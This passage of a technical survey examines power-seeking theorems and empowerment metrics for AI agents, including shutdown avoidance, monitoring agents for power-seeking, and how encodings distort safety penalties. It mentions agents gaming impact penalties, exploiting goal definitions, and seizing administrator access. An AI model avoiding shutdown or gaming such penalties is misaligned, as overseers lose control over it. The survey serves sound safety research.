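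The argument has a limit, which ofer accepted. In a model where the agent can lose all influence on the state, its branch of the tree stops growing at that point, and POWER should track the agent's ability to keep influencing the state. ofer gives the example of a sales chatbot, where the state is the whole conversation. If messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser still count as part of the conversation, POWER is the same everywhere, but if they don't, losing the customer reduces the chatbot's POWER.

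Turner agreed that independent rewards give every state in the unrolled tree the same POWER, but drew the opposite conclusion. A reward function that can depend on the whole log can reward any sequence of actions, so most such functions give an agent no particular reason to stay switched on. If the modeller instead carries the original distribution of rewards into the tree, the rewards ignore the log, and agents tend to avoid being switched off as before. In ofer's view, a log nobody reads is too small a part of the world to remove a general tendency of goal-directed agents, so a measure that changes when someone adds one must be using the wrong distribution.

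The two sides agree about the mathematics. Independent rewards on the longer list and carried-along rewards are different distributions, and each gives the result its defender expects. The logger argument shows that POWER with independent rewards is not invariant under state splitting, but not that real agents are indifferent to being switched off, because that depends on their actual goals.

### Whether the encoding is a fact about the agent

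Turner also answered a broader objection, that the theorems depend on how a theorist draws the graph. For example, someone could imagine that the lower state in the small graph is really a million states that look alike to people. Turner replied that the theorist cannot choose the graph freely. An engineer who builds an agent decides what it receives as input and what it can output, such as game screens and joystick moves. If the next screen depends only on the present screen and move, these choices and the rules of the game determine the model completely.

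Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game. In a model of the game, being caught leads to one terminal state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others open. A critic could suppose that being caught leads to "5 googolplex" different terminal states, in which case optimal agents would tend to let the ghost catch them. That is false in the real game, and anyone can check this by looking at the program, because the supposition is about the agent's inputs.

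One critic accepted that an architecture determines the model, but said that the choice of architecture is then subjective. The same game could be modeled with three states, for the start, being caught and surviving indefinitely. Each choice then leads to a single terminal state, so staying alive is optimal for only half of the reward draws. The critic didn't think every encoding was equally reasonable. Engineers want a model that is simple enough to use and detailed enough for the agent to play well, and encodings that meet both demands may mostly give similar results about power.

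Turner did not claim that only one encoding is right. He recommended considering the encodings that engineers might supply, choosing a distribution of rewards for each, and seeing what the theory predicts. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not argue for this. The calculations for the vase room and the small graph show that the choice can make a large difference in principle. Nobody in the exchange compared the encodings of real systems.

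Turner's reply answers the charge of arbitrariness when the aim is to predict what a particular agent will do. If two engineers build robots with different lists of states, a theory can reasonably make different predictions about them. The reply is a weaker defence of POWER as a safety metric, because a penalty or limit based on POWER could apply differently to the two robots for breaking the same vase.

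The reply also requires that the agent's input contain everything relevant to what happens next. A camera image rarely does, because it leaves out whatever is behind the robot. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems only for agents that see the whole state, and list partial observation as future work. An agent that sees less can compensate by remembering its past inputs and outputs, but if it remembers all its outputs, its memory contains an action log.

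If a language model's state is the text so far, the state is also a complete action log, so Turner's criterion favours ofer's tree. If the conversation always continues to a fixed length, then with independent rewards every text of the same length has the same POWER, including one in which the operators have revoked the model's access to its tools. If revoking access ends the conversation, POWER falls. The result therefore depends on whether the software ends the conversation when access is revoked, which has little to do with how much the model can affect the world.

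### Weighting goals by simplicity

ofer's proposed remedy was to stop treating all reward functions as equally likely and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A reward function that distinguishes a million variants of a lost game takes a long description, so it would count for little. Turner replied that POWER can use any distribution, including this one, but doubted that it would have the effect ofer wanted, since some reward functions that depend on the log are simple to describe.

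Turner's graph gives a rough idea of how much the weighting helps. Suppose we consider only reward functions that give 1 in one named place and 0 elsewhere, and halve a function's weight for each extra bit in its description. Before splitting, there are four functions of equal weight, and going right is optimal for three of them. Suppose the lower state is then split into 1,024 variants among which the agent can choose. Naming one variant takes ten more bits than naming the whole group, so each new function has 1/1,024 of the weight of the original lower one. The new functions together weigh as much as the original, which keeps its weight, so going right is optimal with probability 3/5. With equal weights on the terminal states, the probability would be 3/1,027, or about 0.3%.

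The weighting therefore removes most of the damage in this case, but it depends on the language the modeller uses to describe the rewards. If the language had no word for the group, and its name for each variant were as short as its names for the states on the right, the probability would be 0.3% again. With a simplicity weighting, the modeller has to choose a vocabulary instead of a set of states. This is probably an improvement, because a vocabulary that describes human goals briefly is unlikely to have a separate short word for every arrangement of shards.

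### Later work on power-seeking theorems

Turner has since become much more critical of the early theorems. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about them, he calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, and he recommends *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* as more realistic.

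That paper covers decision-makers that need not be optimal, and counts their parameter settings. In one of its examples, a decision-maker has a parameter with six possible values and chooses A if the value is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. This count also depends on how the settings are listed. If someone lists the first setting ten times, ten of the 15 entries lead to A. A count alone can't determine how to weight the settings, though the physical hardware and training process may do so by giving them real probabilities.

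David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses a re-encoding to argue against the theorems. It replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the terms of the vase example, Dreamland is a free split of the off state, and the two models describe the same situation if the true reward ignores what the agent dreams about.

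Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. They can accept that agents will tend to enter Dreamland, but then designers could prevent the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams about equally, but then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. Turner's view of encodings partly answers this, since a theorist can't add Dreamland to an agent that has no such states. But that view doesn't help if an engineer actually builds Dreamland, because the prediction then depends on whether training tends to produce goals that distinguish one dream from another.

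Thorstad also doubts that counting reassigned rewards reveals much about any real agent. Suppose a man can help an old woman across the road or rob her. Half the ways of assigning his values to these outcomes favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters of the assignments would favour some crime. But he would be no more likely to commit one, because he did not acquire his values at random. Thorstad argues that the same holds for an AI system trained on reasonably good data. Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

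In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution of goals. Tarsney gives each final outcome a random utility and requires that swapping utilities between outcomes does not change the probability of the assignment, that every region of possible utilities has positive probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. The first requirement treats all the listed outcomes alike, so it is not invariant under splitting.

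Even with a fixed list, these assumptions do not always determine which of two positions gives an agent more power. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of ten outcomes and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 0.92, but an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 instead of 0.11. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of random agents under every distribution that meets the three requirements.

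Some of Tarsney's comparisons don't require counting outcomes. If every probability distribution over outcomes that one position offers is also available from another, the second position is at least as good whatever the agent wants. In the vase example, a robot that leaves the vase alone can still break it later in any of the ways now open to it, so in the long run waiting is at least as good as breaking, both in the original model and in all three splits. In Turner's graph, neither direction offers everything the other does, so comparing them requires swapping outcomes, and the result reverses once the lower state has more than three variants to choose from.

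A stronger notion of power in the same paper is more sensitive to how outcomes are described. It requires the better position to extend the worse one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little probability towards whatever it prefers. If each outcome also includes the result of a coin toss that the agent can't influence, no position meets this condition, because heads always has a probability of one half. Tarsney notes that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is arguably impossible if outcomes are divided finely enough.

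Adding an action log invalidates even the comparison that needed no counting. If the outcome includes the log, a robot that waits and then breaks the vase ends with a different log from one that breaks it at once. Waiting then no longer offers every outcome that breaking does, and an agent whose reward depends only on the log could prefer to break the vase immediately.

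## Empowerment and other measures of power

Empowerment measures an agent's control over what happens next without using reward functions, so nobody has to choose a distribution over them, as POWER requires. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register afterwards. In the theory of communication, channel capacity is the most information that a noisy line can carry. Here the action plays the part of the message and the resulting state the part of the signal:

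E(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions fixed in advance, and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is the entropy of S′ in bits, and H(S′|A) is the average entropy that remains once A is known. Their difference is the mutual information between A and S′. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all probability distributions for A, regardless of how the agent actually chooses its actions.

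If every action has a deterministic result, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a maze of 10 by 10 squares. Depending on where it starts, an agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares in five steps, so its empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

### Duplicates and split states

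Relabelling doesn't change empowerment, because names don't enter the formula. Duplicating actions doesn't change it either. If an agent has four distinct moves but its action list contains Right 35 times, the next state still depends only on which of the four moves it makes, so the maximum stays at log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating actions with the same effect as "one logical action". In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that operates doors for a person. Opening a second door to a place the person can already reach doesn't raise the person's empowerment.

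This invariance depends on taking the maximum. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, which is the capacity, from effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under a particular policy. If that policy picks uniformly from the list of actions, listing Right 35 times reduces effective empowerment from 2 bits to 0.52, because the agent nearly always goes right.

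For split states, suppose the modeller adds a detail D to each state. The chain rule gives

I(A; S′, D) = I(A; S′) + I(A; D|S′).

The last term is the information the detail gives about the action beyond what the state already gives. It is never negative, so extra detail can't lower empowerment. It is zero if the action affects the detail only through the state. The table gives one-step empowerment in the vase room, with ten patterns of shards in each split.

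| Model | Vase intact (I) | Vase broken (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| Chance split | 1 | 0 |
| Chosen split | 3.46 | 0 |
| Free split | 1 | 3.32 |

The crude metric that counted possible next states gave a misleading result for the chance split, but empowerment doesn't. The random scatter of the shards adds equally to H(S′) and H(S′|A), so it cancels out. In the other two splits the robot controls the pattern, so the pattern counts in full toward empowerment. A robot that maximised one-step empowerment in the free split would break the vase.

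Looking two steps ahead puts I above B again in the free split, since a robot in I can break the vase and then arrange the shards. But the margin is small, 3.46 bits for I against 3.32 for B, so a written reward worth a fifth of a bit would be enough to make the robot break the vase. In the original model, the reward would have to be worth more than one bit.

### What the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues saw that someone has to decide when two results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result for anyone who looks only at the page, but not for the reader, who feels which hand moved. They base the distinction on what the agent itself can perceive. Turner gives a similar reply about state graphs, where the agent's design determines the encoding.

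Empowerment can also change when only the sensors change. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, every position has the same five-step empowerment. If the agent can also sense the box, positions near it score higher, although the agent can't affect the world in any new way. If the box is fixed to the floor, sensing it makes no difference, as the chain rule predicts. A safety limit on an AI system's empowerment would therefore be easier to meet with a worse camera, which seems like the wrong incentive.

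An agent that senses all its own past actions has an action logger. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so empowerment over n steps is n times the logarithm of the number of actions, wherever the agent is. In the maze, with five actions and five steps, every square would score 11.6 bits, whether it is a dead end or a crossroads. POWER with independent rewards also becomes the same in every state. The logger also removes the invariance under duplicate actions, because the log records which copy the agent used. With 35 copies of Right, the empowerment for one step is 5.25 bits instead of 2.

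Very long horizons also remove the differences in empowerment between squares of the maze, since the agent can eventually reach every square from every other. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful agents see no difference between situations. They conclude that empowerment is informative only if the agent's senses and actions are limited, and leave open what those limits should be.

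### Continuous actions and the size of a unit

When actions and states are continuous and there is no noise, empowerment is infinite, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. Noise alone doesn't solve the problem. An agent that could act with unlimited force could space its actions so far apart that the noise never blurred them. Salge and colleagues therefore also limit the mean square of the action to some number P. If the next state is the action plus normally distributed noise with variance N, then

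E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

A ratio of 3 gives ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit.

For a given physical distribution of actions, mutual information doesn't change under any smooth one-to-one change of coordinates, even a nonlinear one, provided the engineer also converts the noise. But the limit P is a number whose physical meaning depends on the unit. Suppose N is 1 and P is 3, and an engineer switches to a unit of force twice as large while leaving the limit at 3. The agent may now push twice as hard, so the ratio of P to N rises from 3 to 12, and empowerment becomes ½ log₂ 13, or 1.85 bits.

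The same mistake can reverse a ranking of states. Suppose the agent controls one direction of movement in the first state, where an action of size 1 has a squared effect four times the noise variance. In the second state it controls two directions, each with a squared effect twice the noise variance. With P = 1, the first state has 1.16 bits of empowerment and the second has 1 bit. Doubling the unit multiplies the physical limit by four, and the scores become 2.04 and 2.32 bits. The second state now ranks higher, and changing the weight on empowerment cannot restore the original order.

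Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum. At each step, a controller chose from several possible pushes the one with the highest expected empowerment in the next state. With a low limit on the motor's strength, the pendulum swung up and balanced upright. With a higher limit, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and in some cases the pendulum stayed there. The score could legitimately change here because the motor was physically stronger, but a forgotten unit conversion would produce the same behaviour.

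They limited the mean square because this makes the capacity easy to calculate, but say that a fixed range, such as accelerations between −4 and 10 metres per second squared, would suit a robot arm better. A fixed range is also easier to re-encode, since the engineer only has to convert its two ends.

Sorting states into bins also keeps empowerment finite, but the result then depends on where the bin edges fall. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent can reach two bins from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, so it appears to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. Moving the origin by half a unit would reverse this. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends that researchers who compare systems report the bins or the noise model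 and hold them fixed. This makes the comparison consistent but doesn't determine which bins are right.

### The variance of final states

Capacity takes a lot of computation in continuous worlds, so Du and colleagues instead simulated many random futures and took the variance of their final states. An assistant trained with this measure helped people land a simulated spacecraft, mostly by keeping it stable. In a gridworld where a robot moved heavy blocks out of a simulated person's way, the variance worked nearly as well as empowerment. The person reached the goal from a corner in 99% of trials with the variance and 100% with empowerment, but needed an average of 8.8 steps with the variance and 5.2 with empowerment.

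Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes equal noise everywhere and actions whose effects are large compared with the noise. It also lacks most of empowerment's invariances. Suppose an assistant can either free a person's wheelchair, which gives the person's position a variance of 4 square metres, or hand over a thermostat, which gives the room's temperature a variance of 9 square degrees. The proxy favours handing over the thermostat, but if the model records position in centimetres, the variance in position becomes 40,000 square centimetres and the proxy favours freeing the wheelchair.

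Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two equally likely positions at −1 and 1 have a variance of 1, while nine evenly spaced positions from −1 to 1 have a variance of 0.42, even though the nine offer 3.17 bits of choice and the two offer only 1. Duplicate actions also change the variance, because the futures come from random actions. With 35 copies of Right, the variance of a random walker's position after one step, added over the two directions, falls from 1 to 0.20. If a model records where each shard lies, breaking a vase raises the variance even when the shards scatter by chance, so variance fails as a proxy on the one kind of split that true empowerment handles correctly.

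### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by goals instead of distinguishable states. Their 2025 metric is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals g that the person might have, and V(s, g) is the probability that the person would attain g by pursuing it from state s. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

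The formula follows largely from a few requirements. The score must not depend on the goals' names, it must rise with each V, and goals that a choice doesn't affect must not influence the comparison. Together with continuity, these conditions require a sum of separately transformed probabilities. The logarithm makes a fully rational person's power add up across independent games. The exponent ζ is above 1 so that reliable outcomes get more weight. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes scores log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

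This preference for reliability conflicts with invariance under chance splits. Suppose a person in state I decides what happens to the vase, and each final state is a goal. In the original model, the person can attain either goal for certain and has 1 bit of power. If a new model splits the broken state into ten equally likely patterns, the person can attain each pattern with probability 0.1. At ζ = 2 the sum is 1 + 10 × 0.01, and power drops to 0.14 bits. At ζ = 1 the sum is 1 + 10 × 0.1, and power stays at 1 bit. Once the vase is broken, power is 0 in all these cases, so at ζ = 2 the split removes 86% of a robot's reason to protect the vase.

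Changing the exponent does not remove the difficulty. If the choice is between two certain outcomes, and the model also records a coin toss that nobody cares about, there are four final states, each attainable with probability ½. The same is true of a choice between two gambles. The formula's inputs are the same in both situations, so it must give them the same score. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the coin toss matters.

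Events, which are sets of states, supply that knowledge. Heitzig and Potham, who warn about single-state goals and refined world models, propose letting a goal be an event, such as one block in a partition of the final states. If the two goals are "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken", all ten patterns belong to the second. A person in I then has 1 bit of power in the original model and in all three splits, at any ζ, and a person in B has 0. Heitzig and Potham hope that an AI system could derive suitable events from what language models have learned about human goals, without data on any individual.

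Using events doesn't remove the dependence on duplicate actions, which comes from the model of human error. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose imperfectly, with each listed action's probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures rationality and Q is the action's value for the goal. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, and leaving out habits, the person in I has 0.63 bits of power. If the modeller lists breaking the vase ten times, a person who wants to keep it succeeds only 42% of the time in the model, and power falls to 0.21 bits. Heitzig and Potham intend a penalty on extra options for real menus, and with these parameters the robot would offer about six options so as not to overwhelm the person. That reason doesn't apply to duplicate entries in the modeller's list, which don't give the person any more options to consider.

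### Irrelevant control and rewired controls

The choice of goals accounts for most of the difference between this metric and empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two things a robot could do for a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot could block the goals and give the person a board of seven switches that affect none of them, or it could freeze the switches and make every goal attainable. The board gives 9 bits of empowerment, because the person has eight choices (seven switches or none) at each of the three steps. Making the goals attainable gives only 3.70 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none.

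The goal-based metric ranks the two correctly, with 2 bits for the useful option and minus infinity for the board, but it does so because the switches are not on the list of goals. If each final state were a goal, the board would score 6 bits for its 64 attainable settings, and the useful option would score 2.32 bits for its five final states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different family of goals gives different numbers, and that a robot able to influence the choice of family could exploit this.

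Even without irrelevant switches, the two measures often rank states differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and counted every outcome as a goal. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal-based power averaged 0.58, so the two measures ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way.

Empowerment can also be invariant under changes that matter. If someone rewires a keyboard so that each key types a different letter, the capacity from keys to letters stays the same, because the rewiring only relabels the outputs. But a typist who doesn't know the new layout has less control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result for the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow. In their example, one interface delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and another never does, yet both score 0.9 bits.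 Goal-based power distinguishes them because it measures whether the person achieved their goal.

### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows that treating each string a text-based agent reads as a separate state works badly, because different strings can describe the same situation. For example, "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position but would count as two states. The paper's method, EELMA, first uses a language model to convert each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then estimates effective empowerment from how much an action helps to predict later observations.

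They tested this on a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using paraphrased descriptions. Counting strings gave typical errors of 0.30 bits on the gridworld and 0.44 bits on the puzzle, while EELMA gave 0.05 and 0.13. If the wording is random, paraphrasing splits each state into different strings by chance, which would not change the exact mutual information. The counting method failed because it had too few examples of each string, not because of a flaw in the definition.

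Irrelevant text affects empowerment itself when the agent's own actions determine that text. In a test of customer-service agents for a shop, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones, although every model failed at least 93% of the tasks. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid commands, and each kind produced its own error message. These error messages have the same effect as the shards in the chosen split. Treating all error messages as one state would probably remove much of the effect, but Song and colleagues did not test this. In the benchmark's airline tasks, where the agents succeeded more often, empowerment rose with model size.

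They also propose using the estimate to monitor agents for power-seeking. When an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could administer a website, typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) This kind of monitor can work without a list of dangerous actions, but only if the encoding makes gaining administrator access stand out from merely provoking an unusual error message.

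*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains coding assistants to increase the programmer's effective empowerment. The state is the program text so far, and the programmer's actions are mainly the tokens they add. The paper uses the entropy of the next token as an upper bound on the information that token carries about the future text. If the future state is the whole program and nobody deletes anything, the bound is exact, because the program contains the token. The text is a log of the programmer's actions, so empowerment measures only how unpredictable their next token is.

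This leads to a simple training method. A language model estimates the probability of continuations in existing programs, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, leaving less predictable code to the programmer. The probability of a whole continuation doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits it, although a suggestion can end only where a token ends. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to 20 tokens. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's.

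The encoding treats all unpredictable text alike. A programmer choosing among eight equally likely variable names has 3 bits of empowerment, and one choosing between two equally likely algorithms has 1 bit, though the algorithm probably matters more. At the threshold of about 80% that Ellis and colleagues used in simulations, the assistant would stop and wait at both choices. At the user study's threshold of about 6%, it could make either choice itself. The study is evidence that shorter, more predictable suggestions are useful in practice, but it can't show whether programmers kept control of the decisions they cared about, because the training method didn't distinguish those decisions from the rest.

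## Repair by merging equivalent states and actions

Many distortions in these metrics arise because an encoding lists the same state or action several times. The most direct repair is to merge equivalent states and actions and compute the metric on the smaller model. Two modellers who describe the same environment differently should then arrive at the same smaller model, and any formula that doesn't depend on the names of states and actions will give them the same value. Merging doesn't fix distortions caused by the choice of units or time steps, which need separate treatment.

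### Merging states

Bisimulation is the standard test of whether two states are equivalent. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a grouping of the states. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy, for every action a and every group C,

r(s,a) = r(t,a) and P(C|s,a) = P(C|t,a).

Here P(C|s,a) is the probability that a leads from s to some state in C. The second condition refers to the groups that the modeller is trying to find, so nobody can test two states on their own. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, get round this by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them:

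1. Put two states in the same group if every action earns the same reward in both.
2. Look for a group whose states disagree about how likely some action is to lead to some group.
3. Split that group into the largest subgroups whose states agree, and return to step 2.
4. When no group needs splitting, treat each group as a single state.

They prove that this gives the unique coarsest grouping that passes the test, and that solving the reduced model solves the original.

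The chance split of the vase room with ten patterns of shards has 12 states. Only state I earns a reward, so the procedure starts with I in one group and S and the ten patterns in another. Going round the vase leads from S to I with probability 1, while no action leads from a pattern to I, so the procedure moves S into its own group. The ten patterns stay together because every action from any of them keeps the robot within their group. The procedure stops with three groups, which correspond to S, I and B in the original model.

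Merging removes action loggers in the same way. Two logs that end with the vase in the same condition have the same rewards and the same possible futures, so they belong in one group.

### Merging actions

In the chosen split, bisimulation merges the patterns but leaves ten entries for breaking the vase. It also compares actions by name, so two rooms that are mirror images don't match if "left" in one corresponds to "right" in the other. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, remove both limits by grouping pairs of a state and an action. Their homomorphism is the test that the split vase models passed. In symbols, with f(s) and g(s,a) for the state and action that stand for s and a in the smaller model, it requires

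r(s,a) = r′(f(s), g(s,a)) and P(group of u|s,a) = P′(u|f(s), g(s,a)),

where r′ and P′ belong to the smaller model and the group of u contains every state that f sends to u.

Similarly, the procedure first groups state-action pairs by reward, then splits any group whose pairs differ in where they lead. At each stage, it treats two states as one if they appear in the same groups of pairs.

If the chosen split has ten patterns and lists one action, waiting, in each, there are 32 state-action pairs. The 11 in state I earn a reward, and they form two groups because one keeps the robot in I and ten don't. Among the other 21, only going round leads to I, so it forms its own group. The last group contains the ten ways of going through and the ten ways of waiting among the shards. S has pairs in two groups and each pattern has a pair in only one, so S and the patterns are different states. Every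 pair in the last group leads to a pattern, so nothing else needs splitting. The result is the original model, with two actions in S, two in I and one in B. The free split has 104 pairs and reduces to the same five pairs.

Every metric computed on the merged model therefore has its original value in all three splits. Ravindran and Barto convert a policy for the merged model into one for the detailed model by dividing each merged action's probability equally among the actions it represents, though any division with the same total would work.

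Merging can also change a metric in a model that had no duplicates. Suppose a room has 100 vases and the true reward is the number still intact. A homomorphism merges all states with the same number of broken vases, which leaves 101 states. The relative reachability penalty for breaking one vase falls from 0.5 to 1/101, and the penalty for breaking all of them is 100/101. This is arguably an improvement, because the penalty is now proportional to the number of vases broken. But merging can remove distinctions that metrics of freedom or control should count. In one of Ravindran and Barto's grids, the goal is in the north-east corner, so going north and going east from the south-west corner are equally good. An agent in the south-west corner has 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment before merging and 1 bit afterwards, because the two directions now count as one option.

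Merging also requires the whole table of transition probabilities. Ferns and colleagues estimate that computing bisimulation takes about as many operations as the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. If a model instead describes its states by a list of true-or-false features, Dean and Givan show that finding the coarsest grouping can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Planners can use a method that splits groups more than necessary and still get an optimal solution, but the extra groups would distort a safety metric just as extra states do.

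### Correcting an entropy bonus

Baram and colleagues, who ran the experiment with duplicated copies of Right, correct the entropy bonus without building a smaller model. An ordinary bonus gives action a the score −ln π(a|s). In a deterministic world, they replace this with

−ln Σ π(b|s),

where the sum runs over all actions b that lead to the same next state as a, including a itself. The average of this score is the entropy of the next state. With 35 copies of Right, a policy that picks uniformly from the list has an ordinary entropy of 3.64 nats but a corrected entropy of only 0.36, because it nearly always goes right. The corrected bonus is highest when the agent moves in each direction a quarter of the time, however many copies the list contains.

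To find out which actions have the same effect, they train a network to infer the action from the states before and after it. If several actions get a positive probability for a move to the right, those actions are duplicates. A trained network rarely outputs exactly zero, so one version of their algorithm counts only actions whose inferred probability exceeds a threshold. A suitable threshold depends on the number of copies. If the agent uses 35 copies equally, each has an inferred probability of 2.9%, so a threshold of 5% would miss them all.

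Another version avoids this by scoring an action with ln(q/π), where q is the action's inferred probability and π is its probability under the policy. If an agent goes right a quarter of the time and splits that probability equally among the 35 copies, each copy has q = 1/35 and π = 1/140, so its score is ln 4, the same as for a single copy.

This second score also works when actions have random effects. Its average is then the mutual information between the action and the next state, or effective empowerment, so it fully counts differences between patterns of shards that the robot chooses. In the chosen split with ten patterns, the corrected bonus at the first move is highest when the robot breaks the vase with probability 10/11, because the ten ways of going through lead to ten listed states. The modeller therefore has to merge the equivalent states before applying the score.

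### The reward that decides what to merge

All of these mergers of states used the true reward. If the modeller used the written reward instead, the merged model could leave out the vase. Suppose the written reward gives 1 per step once the robot has crossed the room, whichever way it went. The procedure then starts with S in one group and I and all the patterns in another. No action leads out of the second group, so the procedure stops there, with two states and no record of the vase, and the penalty for breaking it is zero. Merging by the written reward therefore disables side-effect penalties when the written reward leaves something out, which is when they are supposed to help.

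Victoria Krakovna similarly argued, in the online discussion that produced the definition of representation invariance, that an attainable utility measure is invariant if and only if the designer defines it on the coarsest representation consistent with the true reward. If people don't care whether a vase is green or blue, an auxiliary reward defined on that representation gives both colours the same value, even after someone adds colour to the model. A random reward defined on the more detailed model could assign value to green vases but not to blue ones.

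Relative reachability needs one more change, because its targets are single states and adding detail changes what counts as a single state. Krakovna solved this by allowing sets of states as targets, so that "a vase is present" becomes "a green vase or a blue vase is present". In the vase room, treating the patterns as one target restores the original penalty of 1/3 in all three splits.

The "only if" is too strong, taken literally. A measure that tracked vases and ignored windows would also be invariant, even if people cared about both. The coarsest representation is special because it gives invariance without leaving out anything that matters. It must be the final grouping from Dean and Givan's procedure, since grouping by reward alone would merge S with B.

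Another participant in the discussion doubted that impact measures could work without a representation very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Finding such a representation might take as much human input as learning people's values, in which case a designer could learn those values instead and have the agent pursue them. Krakovna thought a penalty could depend on human values as long as it was easier to design than a full account of them, and pointed to a method that infers what people care about from the state of the world when the agent starts acting.

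Krakovna's standard seems right, and the vase room suggests that a designer who is unsure whether a distinction matters should usually keep it. Leaving the ten patterns separate in the free split reduces the penalty for breaking the vase from 1/3 to 1/12, but merging the broken vase with the intact one reduces it to zero.

### Air molecules, poisonous gas and butterfly effects

Krakovna's main worry about random auxiliary rewards was that, in the real world, they would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. In the vase room, giving each pattern of shards its own random reward weakened the penalty only slightly when the shards landed by chance, but nearly removed it when the robot could rearrange them. Air molecules would therefore weaken the penalty most for an agent that could control them precisely.

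One way to merge equivalent states is to limit what the agent perceives. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would automatically merge states that differ only in how those molecules are arranged. Krakovna's counterexample is a poisonous gas in a room, which people can't always perceive even though they care whether it is there. An agent limited to human senses would merge a room containing gas that people can't detect with a safe room.

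Turner replied that attainable utility doesn't measure changes in the world, and that a large gain in power should raise it for almost any auxiliary goal, however arbitrary. This is a reasonable argument for using random rewards to detect an agent that is taking control of its surroundings, but a much weaker one for using them to protect a vase, since the vase hardly affects the agent's power.

Merging can't remove butterfly effects, the large, unpredictable consequences of small actions. If someone takes a different route to work, different people may eventually be born. Turner asked whether invariance would help, and the reply was that any reasonable representation has to distinguish worlds with different people in them. The agent could use a model too weak to predict such effects, as people do, but if the penalty ignored them, a capable agent might cause them on purpose. Krakovna was more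 hopeful about penalties based on what an agent can still achieve, because even if every action leads to a different world, breaking a vase makes it harder to have an intact vase in any of them.

### Near-duplicates

Exact merging can give very different results when actions differ only slightly. Suppose 35 buttons all move an agent one metre to the right. The corrected entropy bonus treats them as one action, and the most random policy goes right 25% of the time. If the distances differ by a millimetre from one button to the next, the buttons lead to 35 different states, and the most random policy goes right 92% of the time. A network that can't detect a millimetre difference would still merge them, so the result also depends on how well the network is trained.

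The room with 100 vases has the same problem. The penalty for breaking one vase is 1/101 if the vases are exactly interchangeable. If people value each one differently, even by a penny, no two combinations of broken vases are equivalent, and the penalty goes back to 0.5.

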